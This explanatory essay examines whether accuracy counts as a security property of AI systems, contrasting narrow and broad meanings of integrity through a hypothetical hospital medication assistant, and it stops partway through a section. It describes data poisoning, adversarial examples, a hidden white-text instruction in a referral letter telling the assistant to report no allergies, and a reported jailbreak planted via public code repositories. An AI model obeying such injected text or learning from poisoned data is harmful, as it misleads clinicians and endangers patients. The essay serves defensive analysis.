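# Accuracy of data, information and decisions as a security property of AI systems

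## What an AI system can get wrong: data, information, decisions and actions

The accuracy of an AI system is how closely its stored values, statements, choices and actions agree with what is true or correct for a stated purpose. Security is the protection of a system against people who want to misuse or damage it, and security engineers have traditionally divided it into three goals: keeping secrets, keeping data intact and keeping the service running. Accuracy doesn't fit neatly under these goals. A system can be wrong even when nobody has attacked it, because its builders used poor data or the world has changed since. It can also be wrong because somebody deliberately caused the error, sometimes without breaking into any computer. Whether security has to protect accuracy too is an open question, and the answer may differ between a false record, a false statement, a bad choice and a harmful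 act.

The term "AI system" is broad. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2026 version), a proposal for how organisations should report AI security incidents, adapts a definition from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. It defines an AI system as a machine that works out from its input what prediction, content, recommendation or decision to produce, and whose output can affect the physical world or a virtual one. The paper also distinguishes the model, which is the mathematical object that comes out of training, from the system, which includes the databases, document search and links to other software around the model. A system can therefore give wrong answers because of errors in its database, even if the model is good.

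### The four objects

Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, defines data as symbols in a digital and formalized form that suits storage, communication, interpretation or processing, though this entry is still a proposal. The definition does not require data to be true, so a false allergy entry is still data. Electropedia defines information as knowledge about facts, events, things, processes or ideas that has a particular meaning in a certain context. In ordinary speech nobody can know a falsehood, so the word "knowledge" seems to exclude false information. For AI systems, it works better to define information more loosely as any statement that the system presents as true, whether or not it is.

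A decision is a choice among options. A recommendation counts as a decision because the system has picked an option, even if a person can overrule it. An action is a change the system makes in the world or in another system.

A hypothetical hospital medication assistant is built on a large language model, which generates text, and is linked to the patient records and the pharmacy's ordering software. A patient who is allergic to penicillin comes in with a chest infection. The patient's allergy record is data. The assistant summarises it as "no known allergies", which is information. It then recommends penicillin, which is a decision, and places the order, which is an action.

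Data, information, decisions and actions all occur in training as well as in use. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks and defences from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides the life of a model into a training stage and a deployment stage. In training, the model learns parameters (the numbers inside it) that minimise its error on the training data. In deployment, it processes new inputs in a live setting. Language models are commonly trained in several rounds, first on a large amount of raw internet text, then on a smaller set of answers that people consider ideal, and then by trial and reward, where the reward reflects which of several answers people preferred.

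| Object | In training | In deployment | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Text, past records and labels that the model learns from | The user's question and the records that the system fetches | The allergy record |
| Information | Example answers for the model to imitate | Statements in the output | "No known allergies" |
| Decision | People's verdicts on which answer is better | The option that the system picks | Penicillin |
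| Action | Moves that the model tries out for reward | Commands to other software | The order placed with the pharmacy |

Training makes a model match its training data more closely, but the data may contain errors. If a hospital's old prescriptions show doctors overlooking allergies, a model that fits those prescriptions well will overlook allergies too, and more training of the same kind will not help.

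### How an error passes on

Suppose the patient told an ambulance crew about a bad reaction to penicillin, but nobody recorded it, so the allergy field is blank. The assistant summarizes this as "no known allergies", which is a stronger claim than the blank supports, because the staff may never have asked. Given that summary, the decision to recommend penicillin for the infection is sensible, and the action is accurate because the order matches the recommendation exactly.

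The error could also have started at a later step. The summary may leave out the allergy even though the record is correct. The assistant may pick a drug that a correct summary rules out, or the order for a suitable drug may go to the wrong patient. Good results on one step are therefore weak evidence about the others. An early error also doesn't always cause harm. The blank field doesn't matter if the patient turns out not to need an antibiotic.

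An error passes from one step to the next when each step accepts the previous output without checking it. Vassilev and colleagues note that an application may use a model's output to build a command that then runs without human supervision. They use "agent" to mean software that takes such steps on its own towards a goal somebody has set. An agent built on a language model also puts the result of each step back into the model's input, so an earlier error can affect later outputs. For example, the penicillin order becomes a line in the patient's medication history, and a week later the assistant may treat that line as a sign that the patient tolerates penicillin.

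To illustrate with made-up numbers, if each of the four steps is right 99% of the time, independently of the others, and every error carries through to the final order, the order is right with probability 0.99⁴, or about 0.961. Roughly 3.9% of orders are then wrong. A pharmacist who stops nine out of ten wrong orders would reduce that to about 0.4%, which looks worthwhile.

But this assumes that she can recognise every kind of error. If she checks the order against the same allergy record, she misses every error that comes from the record (1 order in 100) and catches only nine tenths of the rest. The errors she misses now total about 1.3 in 100 orders, more than three times as many as before. To do better she needs evidence that is independent of the record, and the easiest source to consult is probably the patient. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the agency's AI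 Risk Management Framework that is now under revision, allows for such a check, saying that managing the risk may need to include human intervention where the AI system cannot detect or correct errors.

### Accuracy, trueness and precision

Metrologists have had to use the word "accurate" carefully for much longer than AI developers have. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), which maintains the international vocabulary of measurement, defines *measurement accuracy* as the closeness of agreement between a measured value and the true value. ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2023), the first part of the international standard ISO 5725, gives nearly the same definition but uses an accepted reference value in place of the true one. Machine learning practitioners usually call the reference value "ground truth".

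NIST takes its definition of accuracy for AI from a related technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 5723 of 2022. Accuracy is the "closeness of results of observations, computations, or estimates to the true values" or to values "accepted as being true". Because the definition includes computations and estimates, it applies to software as well as to laboratory measurements. For example, a predicted risk of infection is an estimate, though nobody has measured anything to get it.

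ISO lists four origins for an accepted value: scientific principles; a value that a national or international organisation has assigned on the basis of experiments; a consensus from joint experimental work by a scientific or engineering group; and, when none of these is available, the mean of a specified population of measurements. Any error that all the measurements share will also be in the mean. In the hospital, a supervised allergy test could serve as the reference for the record, but there is no such test for the recommendation. The best available reference may be what a panel of pharmacists would have prescribed, which is similar to ISO's consensus value. A system that matches the panel's choices every time will also reproduce the panel's mistakes.

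ISO divides accuracy into *trueness* and *precision*. Trueness is how close the average of a large number of results comes to the reference value, and the gap between the two is the *bias*, or systematic error. Precision is how close independent results come to one another. It depends only on random errors and is usually measured by the standard deviation. "Bias" was the established term, but "trueness" was introduced later because members of some professions, including doctors and lawyers, had philosophical objections to "bias".

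Two bathroom scales make the difference plain. The patient weighs 70 kg. The first scale gives 73.0, 73.1 and 72.9: very precise, with a bias of 3 kg. The second gives 66, 70 and 74, with no bias and a lot of scatter. Statisticians often combine the two parts in the mean squared error, the average of the squared distances from the reference value, which works out as

mean squared error = bias² + standard deviation².

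By that measure the scales are similar, at 9.0 and 10.7, but their errors need different remedies. A nurse can reduce the second scale's error by taking more readings and averaging them. The first scale will still show 73 however many times she weighs the patient, so a dose that depends on body weight will be too high every time. The formula is a convention, and JCGM warns that there is no established method for giving accuracy a number.

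Strictly, ISO covers only measurements that yield a single value on a continuous scale, such as a weight or a dose. For an allergy entry or a choice of drug, the vocabulary applies by analogy, with counts of false alarms and misses in place of bias and standard deviation. The analogy is still useful. If the assistant gives varying answers when asked the same question ten times, it has a precision problem, and taking the most common answer may help. If the allergy field is blank, the assistant may well produce "no known allergies" all ten times, and that consistency is easy to mistake for correctness.

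Precision also depends on which conditions stay the same between results. ISO calls precision "repeatability" when results come from the same method, operator, equipment and place within a short time, and "reproducibility" when they come from different laboratories, operators and equipment. An assistant may give very consistent results in the hospital that tested it and much less consistent ones in another, where the nurses fill in the allergy form differently. Similarly, NIST wants accuracy figures to come with realistic test sets that represent the conditions of expected use.

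The word "accurate" also causes confusion in practice because, as JCGM observes, people apply it to a single value, to a set of values and to the instrument that produces them. An assistant with an excellent record over ten thousand patients is accurate in the last sense, but its summary for a particular patient may still be false.

### The CIA triad and the attacker

The three traditional goals of information security are confidentiality, integrity and availability, known as the CIA triad. Bieringer and colleagues take their definitions from the 2018 edition of ISO/IEC 27000, an international vocabulary for information security. Confidentiality means that information does not reach unauthorised people, organisations or processes. Availability means that those with authorisation can access and use the system on demand. Integrity is the "property of accuracy and completeness", although many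 security engineers use the word more narrowly to mean that nobody has changed the data or the system without authority.

A claim that a system meets any of these goals needs to state the attacker's powers, because a system that resists one attacker may not resist a more capable one. Vassilev and colleagues describe attackers by their goals, what they can control and what they know. An attacker might control part of the training data, the model's parameters, its source code, the inputs it receives in use, or the outside documents it reads, but many can only send it questions. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, a black-box attacker knows little or nothing, and gray-box attackers fall in between. The white-box assumption is strong, and is used to test a system against the worst case. Black-box attacks are more practical, since they need only the access that ordinary users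 have.

For the medication assistant, the attacker might be the company that supplied the model, a clerk who can edit records, or a visitor who can hand in a letter. The claim that the assistant withstands attack means something different depending on which attacker is meant.

*Data poisoning* is placing false or crafted items in data that a model will learn from, such as bogus case reports on a website that a developer later copies for training. An *adversarial example* is an input altered, often slightly, so that the model gives a wrong output. In a well-known case, a model classified altered stop signs as speed limit signs. *Prompt injection* is text in a model's input that the model wrongly treats as an instruction from its user or operator, which can happen because language models receive instructions and data through the same channel. *Retrieval-augmented generation* is a common design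 in which the system answers from documents it fetches when asked, as well as from what the model learned, so anyone who can write one of those documents can use it to attack the system.

An accident and an attack can leave the same wrong order in the pharmacy, but in an attack someone chooses the error. If an assistant gets one summary in a hundred wrong by accident, the errors affect whichever patients happen to have awkward records, and a test on ordinary patients will give a fair idea of how often they occur. An attacker looks for an input that fails and then uses it on a patient of his choosing, so the one-in-a-hundred rate does not indicate how often he will succeed. For example, he could hand in a referral letter with an instruction to report no allergies, written in white text on the white page. If the assistant follows the instruction, the summary is false even though the allergy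 record is correct and nobody has touched the hospital's software.

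## How accuracy differs from integrity

The visitor with the white text damaged the assistant's integrity if integrity requires information to be accurate, but not if it only requires that nobody has made unauthorised changes. Readers often have to guess which of these a security engineer means.

### Two meanings of integrity

In *A Revised Framework of Information Security Principles*, Teixeira and de Sá-Soares collected definitions of integrity from dictionaries, standards and textbooks and found two main streams. One requires information to be complete, accurate and correct, and the other requires protection against unauthorised manipulation, modification and destruction. Most of the definitions concern who may change the information, but a few belong to both streams. One study guide for security professionals, for example, requires data to be truthful and to be changed only with authority.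 Teixeira and de Sá-Soares regard the two streams as complementary but found no consensus.

Integrity in the narrow sense means that nobody has changed the data or the system without authority. The broad sense also requires the data or the system to be accurate and complete.

The US Congress chose something close to the narrow sense for federal agencies. In title 44 of the United States Code, integrity means guarding against improper modification or destruction of information, and it includes authenticity and nonrepudiation (a sender's inability to deny having sent a message). The word "improper" could cover more than unauthorised changes. A clerk who has permission to edit allergy records but fills them with guesses is arguably modifying them improperly.

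The best-known definition of integrity in terms of accuracy comes from ISO/IEC 27000, an overview of the international standards for managing information security. The 2018 edition, which Bieringer and colleagues used, supplied vocabulary for the whole family of standards. A new edition, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), replaced it in July 2026. Its foreword says that it is no longer a terminology document and defines only the terms it uses. IsecT's *Slimline ISO/IEC 27000 published* (2026), a note for users of the standards, reports that 12 definitions remain and 65 have gone. The final draft, which ISO/IEC put to a vote between April and June, also had 12 definitions and still defined integrity as the "property of accuracy and completeness", so the published edition almost certainly does too.

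The same draft defines information security as the preservation of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Taken literally, this makes keeping information accurate part of security, and the draft lists human error among the threats, along with fraud and sabotage. But a record has to be accurate before anyone can preserve its accuracy. If a nurse wrote the allergy down wrongly, the definition doesn't settle whether her mistake is a security failure.

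The ISO/IEC test also requires completeness. The blank allergy field from the ambulance case passes the narrow test, because it contains no false statement and nobody has altered it, but it fails the ISO/IEC test because it is incomplete. Dhillon and Backhouse, two of the writers whom Teixeira and de Sá-Soares reviewed, argued that integrity also depends on whether staff can interpret the data by the organisation's own rules. On their view, a ward has an integrity problem if half the nurses read a blank as "no allergies" and the other half read it as "nobody asked", even if no stored value changes.

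### Other names for accuracy

Some writers avoid the ambiguity by listing accuracy as a separate property to protect, as Whitman and Mattord do in a textbook on information security. They define information as accurate when it is free from mistakes and has the value the user expects. In their example of a bank account, a teller may add or subtract too much, or the account holder may write the wrong amount in his own register of payments. As Teixeira and de Sá-Soares point out, both people have authority to make the entry, so a definition that covers only unauthorised changes will miss the error.

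Whitman and Mattord's example is better than their definition. A second teller who corrects the balance also modifies it, so they can't be right that any modification, intentional or not, makes information inaccurate. The user's expectations don't determine accuracy either, since a customer who has forgotten about a cheque will expect a balance that is too high.

Donn Parker, a specialist in computer crime, used the word "authenticity" for something similar to accuracy. For him, integrity means that information is complete, sound and unchanged from a previous state, and authenticity means that it is valid and represents reality. He imagined a distributor who puts a famous publisher's name on the disks and title screens of an obscure publisher's computer game. In Parker's view, the relabelled game has integrity because it is complete and identifies a publisher, but it lacks authenticity because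 it identifies the wrong one.

I expect many engineers would object that the distributor altered the title screens without permission, which is a clear breach of integrity in the narrow sense. The name "authenticity" is also a problem, because engineers more often use it to mean that a message or person is what it claims to be, which concerns origin and not truth. A letter can be authentic in that sense and still be wrong about the patient's allergies.

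The US Office of Management and Budget, which supervises federal agencies on the president's behalf, issued guidelines in 2002 that divide the quality of information agencies publish into utility, objectivity and integrity. Accuracy is part of objectivity, along with clarity, completeness and freedom from bias. Integrity is the protection of information against unauthorised access or revision, so that nobody corrupts or falsifies it. A wrong unemployment figure on a well-protected agency website would therefore lack objectivity but still have integrity.

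Teixeira and de Sá-Soares define integrity, accuracy and authenticity separately. Integrity means that only authorised people and processes change information and systems, and only in an authorised manner. Accuracy means freedom from errors, flaws and omissions, so completeness becomes part of accuracy rather than integrity. Authenticity means that information accords with a particular reality and that somebody can verify this. Integrity and accuracy are easy to tell apart, but authenticity overlaps heavily with accuracy, since information that accords with reality is presumably also free from errors.

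### Clark and Wilson's model

In 1987 David Clark, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney published a paper comparing military and commercial security. They argued that the US Department of Defense's criteria for trusted computers, known as the Orange Book, concentrated on secrecy and neglected protection against fraud and error in records, which is what businesses mostly need. *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* (Katzke and Ruthberg, 1989) reprinted the paper with the proceedings of a workshop where 38 specialists discussed it. Their model is still useful here because it deals with both authority and truth, and shows how much of each a computer can enforce.

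Clark and Wilson start by dividing data into constrained items, which the system protects, and unconstrained items, which it does not yet trust. In the hospital, the allergy record would be constrained and a newly arrived referral letter would be unconstrained. A change to the allergy record then goes through several steps:

1. The nurse proves who she is.
2. She picks a program, such as "add allergy". She can't edit the record directly.
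3. The system looks up whether this nurse may run this program on this record. Only a security officer can change the list of permitted combinations.
4. The program checks her input and either turns it into a valid entry or rejects it.
5. The program makes the whole change or none of it, and adds an entry to a log for auditors.

A program that does this properly carries out what Clark and Wilson call a *well-formed transaction*. Their model for it is double-entry bookkeeping. If the pharmacy pays £500 for antibiotics, the cash account falls by £500 and the stock account rises by £500. Recording only one change would leave the books unbalanced, so the program must record both or neither.

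The reasoning is an induction. Let *V*(*S*) mean that the records are valid in state *S*, and suppose that every permitted program *T* preserves validity:

if *V*(*S*), then *V*(*T*(*S*)).

If the records are valid at the start, they remain valid after any number of permitted changes. The model establishes that starting point with *integrity verification procedures*, which check that the constrained data are valid when the procedures run. Clark and Wilson compared them to an audit, in which accountants balance the books and also reconcile them with the outside world.

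Balancing a stock record is different from reconciling it with the stock. Suppose a pharmacy starts the month with 120 boxes of penicillin, receives 30 and dispenses 50, and its record shows 100. The record is *internally consistent* because 120 + 30 − 50 = 100, which a computer can confirm from the record alone. But if somebody has stolen ten boxes, only 90 are on the shelf, and the record lacks *external consistency*, which is agreement with the things that the data describe. Arithmetic on the record can't reveal the theft, so somebody has to count the boxes.

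Clark and Wilson accepted that a computer usually cannot observe the outside world, so they relied on people for external consistency, through *separation of duty*. In the workshop's purchasing example, one person requests the goods, another issues the purchase order, a third receives the delivery and a fourth authorises payment. The receiver has no reason to sign for goods that never came, so a thief who places false orders needs an accomplice. Separation of duty also catches some honest mistakes, because the receiver will notice that the boxes contain ibuprofen. It works much less well if the receiver copies the quantities from the purchase order instead of opening the boxes.

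In their summary of the workshop, Parker and Peter Neumann sort the model's rules into enforcement rules, which the computer applies automatically, and certification rules, which need human judgement. Enforcement rules cover logins, permissions and the ban on direct editing. The rules about well-formed transactions, separation of duty and checking data against the real world are certification rules. Katzke and Ruthberg record that the model is structured to minimise certification rules, since certification is generally much harder than enforcement. External consistency, the part of the model closest to accuracy, therefore falls in the part that is hardest to automate.

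Wilson reported on a group at the workshop that discussed how well a system corresponds to reality, but the participants did not settle on a definition of integrity. NIST held a second workshop in January 1989 with 66 people. According to Ruthberg and Polk's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Data Integrity* (1989), a draft definition by the security consultant Robert Courtney got a mixed reception, and the participants again did not agree on what data integrity is. They did agree on objectives for data quality, which included authorisation, internal consistency, "real world" correspondence and the prevention of missing, wrong or extra data, so they wanted to protect accuracy whether or not it was called integrity.

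Only the telecommunications group at that second workshop concluded that it could meet its objectives with existing technology. Ruthberg and Polk give no single reason, but a plausible one is that a network only has to deliver the message as sent, and the receiving end can check this by comparing the sent and received messages. The group on models was furthest from its goals. It reported that theories of confidentiality transfer badly to integrity and that nobody had a completely satisfactory model.

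### Four versions of an allergy record

The definitions are easiest to compare on a single record. Suppose a patient's only allergy is to penicillin, and the allergy entry in her record is either "penicillin" or "none known".

| What happened to the record | Accurate | Narrow integrity | Accurate and complete | Broad integrity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A nurse enters "penicillin" and nobody changes it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
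| A nurse enters "none known" by mistake | No | Yes | No | No |
| An intruder changes "none known" to "penicillin" | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| An intruder changes "penicillin" to "none known" | No | No | No | No |

All four combinations of accuracy and narrow integrity are possible, so neither property implies the other.

The nurse's mistake is similar to that of Whitman and Mattord's bank teller. Clark and Wilson's controls could easily miss it, because the nurse is who she claims to be, she has permission, "none known" is a valid entry, and the log correctly records what she did. The mistake will be found only if somebody compares the record with the patient. A second nurse might do this at admission by asking the patient again.

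The intruder who corrects the record is less realistic, but he could be the patient's brother, who guesses a password after complaining twice about the error. Under the literal ISO/IEC wording, he has improved integrity, because the record was inaccurate and is now accurate. Most security engineers would find this an odd way to describe a break-in. The hospital has good reason to worry about what else he changed, and the next intruder might do harm. The broad sense of integrity therefore needs the words "as well as unaltered", which don't appear in the ISO/IEC definition.

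The usual technical protection for narrow integrity, a *cryptographic hash*, would also give unhelpful results in these two cases. The hash is a short value computed from a file, and any change to the file will almost certainly change it. If the hospital stores a hash of each record when a nurse saves it and later checks the record against that hash, the check will pass the nurse's false entry and flag the brother's true one. If an administrator then restores the backup, the false entry will return.

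How much the difference matters depends on where errors come from. In a hypothetical hospital, nurses get 3% of allergy records wrong and intruders falsify one record in 10,000. Perfect protection against tampering would reduce the share of wrong records from about 3.01% to 3%. But this comparison understates the value of the protection if intruders choose their victims, because a single falsified record could kill a patient.

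### Stale records, signed falsehoods and false training text

The accuracy of data can also change while the data stays the same. Suppose the hospital recorded the allergy correctly in 2015, and a supervised test in 2026 shows that the patient now tolerates penicillin. Nobody has changed the record, so it still has integrity in the narrow sense, but "allergic to penicillin" is now false. The record became inaccurate because nobody modified it, which is the reverse of what Whitman and Mattord's definition would suggest. The induction in Clark and Wilson's model doesn't prevent this. It guarantees that permitted changes keep the data valid, but the world can change without any program running, so somebody has to compare the data with reality again from time to time.

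Whether a record stays accurate depends largely on its wording. "The patient had a rash after penicillin in March 2015" will still be true in 2050, whereas "The patient is allergic to penicillin" may not be. However, the dated record leaves the doctor to work out whether the rash still matters.

A family doctor might write "no known drug allergies" in a digitally signed letter to a hospital about a patient who does have a drug allergy. A *digital signature* is a value that the signer computes from a document with a secret key and that others can check with the matching public key. If the check succeeds, the hospital has strong evidence that somebody with the doctor's key signed these exact words and that nobody has changed them since. It has no direct evidence about whether the patient has an allergy. The letter is authentic by origin and has narrow integrity, but it is inaccurate and fails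 Parker's version of authenticity.

The signature has some indirect value. The doctor can't easily deny writing the letter later, which gives him a reason to be careful, and the hospital knows whom to ask about it. If he is usually right about allergies, knowing that he wrote the letter is evidence that it is accurate. But that evidence comes from his record, so a valid signature from a careless doctor would be much weaker evidence.

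Training a language model raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. A developer might download a million medical web pages, store a hash of each page, run the training software without a fault and sign the finished model. If some of the pages recommend a useless remedy and the model learns to recommend it too, its medical advice is wrong even though every hash and signature is valid. The data, the software and the model all have integrity in the narrow sense, and the model may even accurately predict what such pages contain.

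In that version of the story, the false pages are honest mistakes. Suppose instead that a seller of the remedy put them on his own website, hoping developers would copy them. This is data poisoning, even though the seller was entitled to edit his own site and changed none of the developer's files. Whether he breached narrow integrity depends on where the system's boundary lies and whose authority counts. If the protected object is the stored dataset, he did not, because his pages arrived exactly as he published them. If it is the developer's process for choosing training data, he did, because he interfered with that process without permission. I think the second reading is closer to what security engineers care about, but a hash of the dataset can't detect that kind of interference.

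### Where AI security classifications put accuracy

Researchers in AI security have inherited this ambiguity, and they often add to it by applying "integrity" to a model's outputs as well as to its files. *AI Security Map* (Kato, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2025), a classification from the Japanese company KDDI Research, lists accuracy as one of six properties outside the CIA triad, along with explainability, output fairness, safety, controllability and trustworthiness. Under its definitions, an AI system has accuracy if it is accurate enough for its objectives, and integrity if nobody has tampered with the models and algorithms and the outputs "are as expected".

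That last clause may bring accuracy back into integrity. If the expected output is the correct one, then an untampered model that makes a mistake lacks integrity, and the separate entry for accuracy is nearly redundant. If the expected output is whatever the model normally produces, then a model that always recommends the useless remedy counts as having integrity. Under either reading, the visitor with the white text probably breached integrity, since nobody expects an assistant to report "no known allergies" for a patient whose record lists an allergy.

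The wording also affects one of the map's main findings. Kato and colleagues trace the loss of each of the six other properties to compromised integrity, and conclude that integrity is the most influential element in the information system. For accuracy, they list a fall in predictive accuracy as the harm, compromised integrity as its source, and methods for defending integrity as the remedy. But they assembled this classification by hand from published papers, and ran no experiment to measure how often lost accuracy comes from an attack. If integrity includes outputs being as expected, inaccurate outputs follow from a loss of integrity almost by definition. In the narrow sense of integrity, the claim would be false in general, because the nurse's mistake and the honest but wrong web pages both reduce accuracy without any tampering.

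The same map lists falling performance in two more places. Degraded performance from contaminated training data is under integrity, as a result of poisoning, and a continuous decrease in predictive accuracy is under availability when it degrades or stops the service. Hallucination, in which a language model generates a false statement and presents it as true, is under trustworthiness, although it looks like a failure of accuracy.

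The 2025 edition of the NIST catalogue by Vassilev and colleagues classifies attacks by what the attacker wants, and it counts some attacks on accuracy as attacks on availability. Poisoning that makes a model worse on inputs in general counts as an attack on availability, because it can make the model useless to everyone, while poisoning that produces a particular wrong output chosen by the attacker counts as an attack on integrity. If an attacker makes the medication assistant wrong about 40% of all patients, the staff will soon notice and stop using it, much as if he had switched it off, but they will go on trusting it if he makes it wrong about only one.

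This is a sensible way to sort attacks, since the two attackers need different methods and the hospital needs different alarms. But it's a poor way to track accuracy, because it separates errors by the attacker's purpose and accidental errors have no attacker. A hospital that sorted incidents this way could file the same rise in wrong summaries under integrity or availability, depending on what the attacker wanted. If an outdated drug list caused the rise, neither category would fit.

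## Whether accuracy is a security property

If an outdated drug list makes the assistant's summaries worse, most hospitals will not call their security team. They probably will if somebody made the summaries worse on purpose. The case for making accuracy a security property therefore starts from the attacker:

1. A security property is one that a system must keep against an attacker with stated powers.
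2. An attacker can make an AI system wrong through permitted acts alone, such as publishing a web page or submitting an input.
3. So the attack can succeed while the system keeps its integrity in the narrow sense.
4. So security engineers must either widen integrity to cover accuracy or protect accuracy in its own right.

The argument also depends on the unstated assumption that stopping such attacks is a job for security engineers, not for doctors or software testers.

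### Properties and attackers

Under this definition, almost any property can become a security property. The temperature of a vaccine fridge is normally a matter for maintenance staff, but it becomes a security matter if somebody wants to spoil the vaccines and can reach the thermostat. Accuracy can become a security property in the same way, though not for every system, since nobody has much reason to attack the accuracy of, for example, a program that writes limericks.

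According to *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), researchers who study an attack for security reasons should list the attacker's powers and give at least one convincing example of a situation where the attacker's rules would apply. For the medication assistant, the rules might be that a visitor can hand in one letter, doesn't know which model the hospital uses and can't edit records.

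Cryptographers define security through a game, which the attacker wins by causing a specified failure using only a listed set of powers. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) sets up such a game for AI systems and includes preventing incorrect and unreliable responses in its definition of integrity. Deciding whether the attacker has won is difficult when the failure is a false statement. A computer can check whether a forged signature passes verification, but checking a summary of a patient's allergies requires somebody who knows what the patient is actually allergic to.

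### Attacks that use permitted acts

The seller who put false claims on his own website was hypothetical, but something similar has apparently happened. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) reports that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used the repositories to train its R1 model, and the text let users get around the model's safety restrictions. The paper's source is an account the researcher co-wrote, so this isn't independent evidence, and the attack targeted the model's restrictions rather than its accuracy. But the seller's claims could enter training data by the same route.

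In *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, Papernot (2018) imagines a medical insurer whose model sorts people into three groups: high risk of cancer, high risk of diabetes, and low risk. If the insurer submits the records of a patient whose condition is nearsightedness, no group is suitable, but the model must still pick one, even if it has learned its task perfectly. Papernot attributes the problem to people expecting correct predictions on inputs that nobody has vouched for. An attacker only has to find such an input and submit it, which is an ordinary use of the system.

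As with the seller, a critic could object that these acts only look permitted. The hospital lets visitors hand in letters, but it never let them control the assistant, so any such control is unauthorised and breaches even narrow integrity. Several researchers use "integrity" in roughly this way. Banerjee and Aarne define AI integrity as freedom from secret or unauthorised modifications, and still count the repository text as an attack on it. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) places adversarial examples and prompt injection under *system integrity*, meaning that a system performs its intended function unimpaired and free from unauthorised manipulation. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) defines attacks on integrity without reference to authority, as those that induce outputs of the attacker's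 choosing.

The objection works well for the letter with white text. The hospital accepts letters as a source of facts, not instructions, so a visitor whose letter gives the assistant an order has exceeded his authority, and this is clear without knowing the patient's allergies.

It works badly for a plain lie. Suppose the letter falsely states, in ordinary black type, that the patient has no drug allergies. The hospital allows letters to supply facts about patients, and an honest doctor who had misread his notes could have sent an identical letter. The hospital could forbid false letters, but then its idea of authority would already include accuracy. It could forbid only deliberate lies, but checking the text would not show which of the two letters broke the rule.

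The plain lie therefore illustrates the argument better. If the assistant treats it as true, the summary is false even though nobody has altered the records or software or given the assistant an order.

### Four places to put accuracy

*The Age of Integrity*, an essay by the security specialist Bruce Schneier, takes the widest view of integrity. His definition covers keeping data correct from collection to deletion. He considers it a breach when a system fails to guarantee that its data is accurate, even if nobody manipulated the data. He compares this to a website that leaves personal data exposed, which is a privacy breach even if nobody looks at the data. He wants to revive the word "integrous" for systems that have integrity, to match "confidential" and "available", the adjectives for security's other two goals. He also calls for research on how to design such systems, measure their integrity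 and recover when it fails.

A broad definition has a practical advantage, because a false allergy record is equally dangerous whether a nurse or an intruder wrote it. But the comparison with the website is weaker than it looks. The exposed website is a breach because somebody could have read the data, so the equivalent for accuracy is a record that somebody could have falsified, not one that a nurse got wrong by mistake.

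The usual objection to treating accuracy as a security property is that every bug would then count as a security failure. Schneier on Security's *The AI Agents of Tomorrow Need Data Integrity* comes close to accepting this. Its examples of integrity failures include the Ariane 5 rocket, which self-destructed in 1996 after software converted a 64-bit number to 16 bits, and the Mars Climate Orbiter, which burned up in 1999 because one program used pound-seconds and another expected newton-seconds. Neither failure involved an attacker, but the same list includes prompt injection and the Russian attack on the software company SolarWinds. A security team responsible for all of these would need to understand ordinary software errors as well as attacks.

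Bieringer and colleagues narrow the definition of an AI security incident by requiring harm. An event counts only if it affects confidentiality, integrity or availability and also leads to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of certain rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. This excludes harmless typing errors, but an accident involving an AI system that destroyed a $370 million rocket would still count, because the rocket is property.

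A better reply is to ask whether an attacker could cause or exploit the error. Software engineers already do this with bugs, which they call vulnerabilities only if an attacker could exploit them. If the assistant misreads the allergy section in one clinic's letters because of their layout, that is a bug. It is also a vulnerability if a visitor can copy the layout.

In the map by Kato and colleagues, accuracy suffers when integrity fails. This is useful because it directs security engineers to causes they know how to address. The plain lie fits the map only if integrity is used in its wider sense. Protecting a model's accuracy also preserves it for malicious users. Kato and colleagues point out that attackers can exploit accuracy, for example by using a language model to write malware.

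*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) distinguishes safety, which deals with unintended harm, from security, which deals with deliberate attacks. Wrong medical advice caused by limited training data is a safety failure, whereas prompt injection and data poisoning are security matters. On this view, most inaccuracy is not a security problem.

They illustrate the division with a message from Alice to Bob. Noise on the line may corrupt the message, so Alice adds a *checksum*, a short value that she computes from the text and Bob computes again on arrival. A checksum catches accidents, but an attacker who changes the message can compute a new one. To stop him, Alice needs a *message authentication code*, a short value that also depends on a secret key only she and Bob share.

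The example shows why accidents and attacks need different tools, but Alice wants the message to arrive unchanged in both cases. Similarly, an accurate summary can be a safety goal when the threat is a careless nurse and a security goal when the threat is a liar. The difference between accidental and deliberate threats doesn't show that accuracy is only a safety property or only a security property.

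Intent is also hard to determine at the time. The hospital first notices a wrong summary, and may never learn whether the letter behind it was deliberately false or a mistake. Qi and colleagues instead define safety as preventing harm that the system does to the outside world, and security as protecting the system from malicious outsiders. By their definitions, the visitor's attack is a security failure and the patient's allergic reaction is a safety failure, so the incident needs both the security and safety teams.

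Qi and colleagues also give reasons against having either the safety team or the security team take over the other's work. Medical device manufacturers already had a framework for managing safety risks, but the US Food and Drug Administration still had to issue guidance on cybersecurity in 2014. A security team that thinks only about determined attackers may reject a cheap measure that an attacker could get around, even if it would prevent many accidents.

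The remaining option is to define integrity narrowly and make accuracy a separate goal. The hospital can then still check for tampering as usual, and can use accuracy as the single measure for the attacks that NIST divides between availability and integrity. *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (2020) observes that the common attacks on the "availability" of AI systems result from large-scale violations of output integrity.

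This arrangement seems the clearest, but the argument from attackers supports only part of it. It gives security engineers a reason to protect a system's accuracy under attack, but not to take responsibility for the outdated drug list unless an attacker can exploit it.

### Average and worst-case accuracy

Accuracy under attack is a different quantity from accuracy in ordinary use. Let *f* be the model, *x* an input, *y* the correct answer, and *D* the distribution of cases that the system can expect. Ordinary accuracy is an average over those cases:

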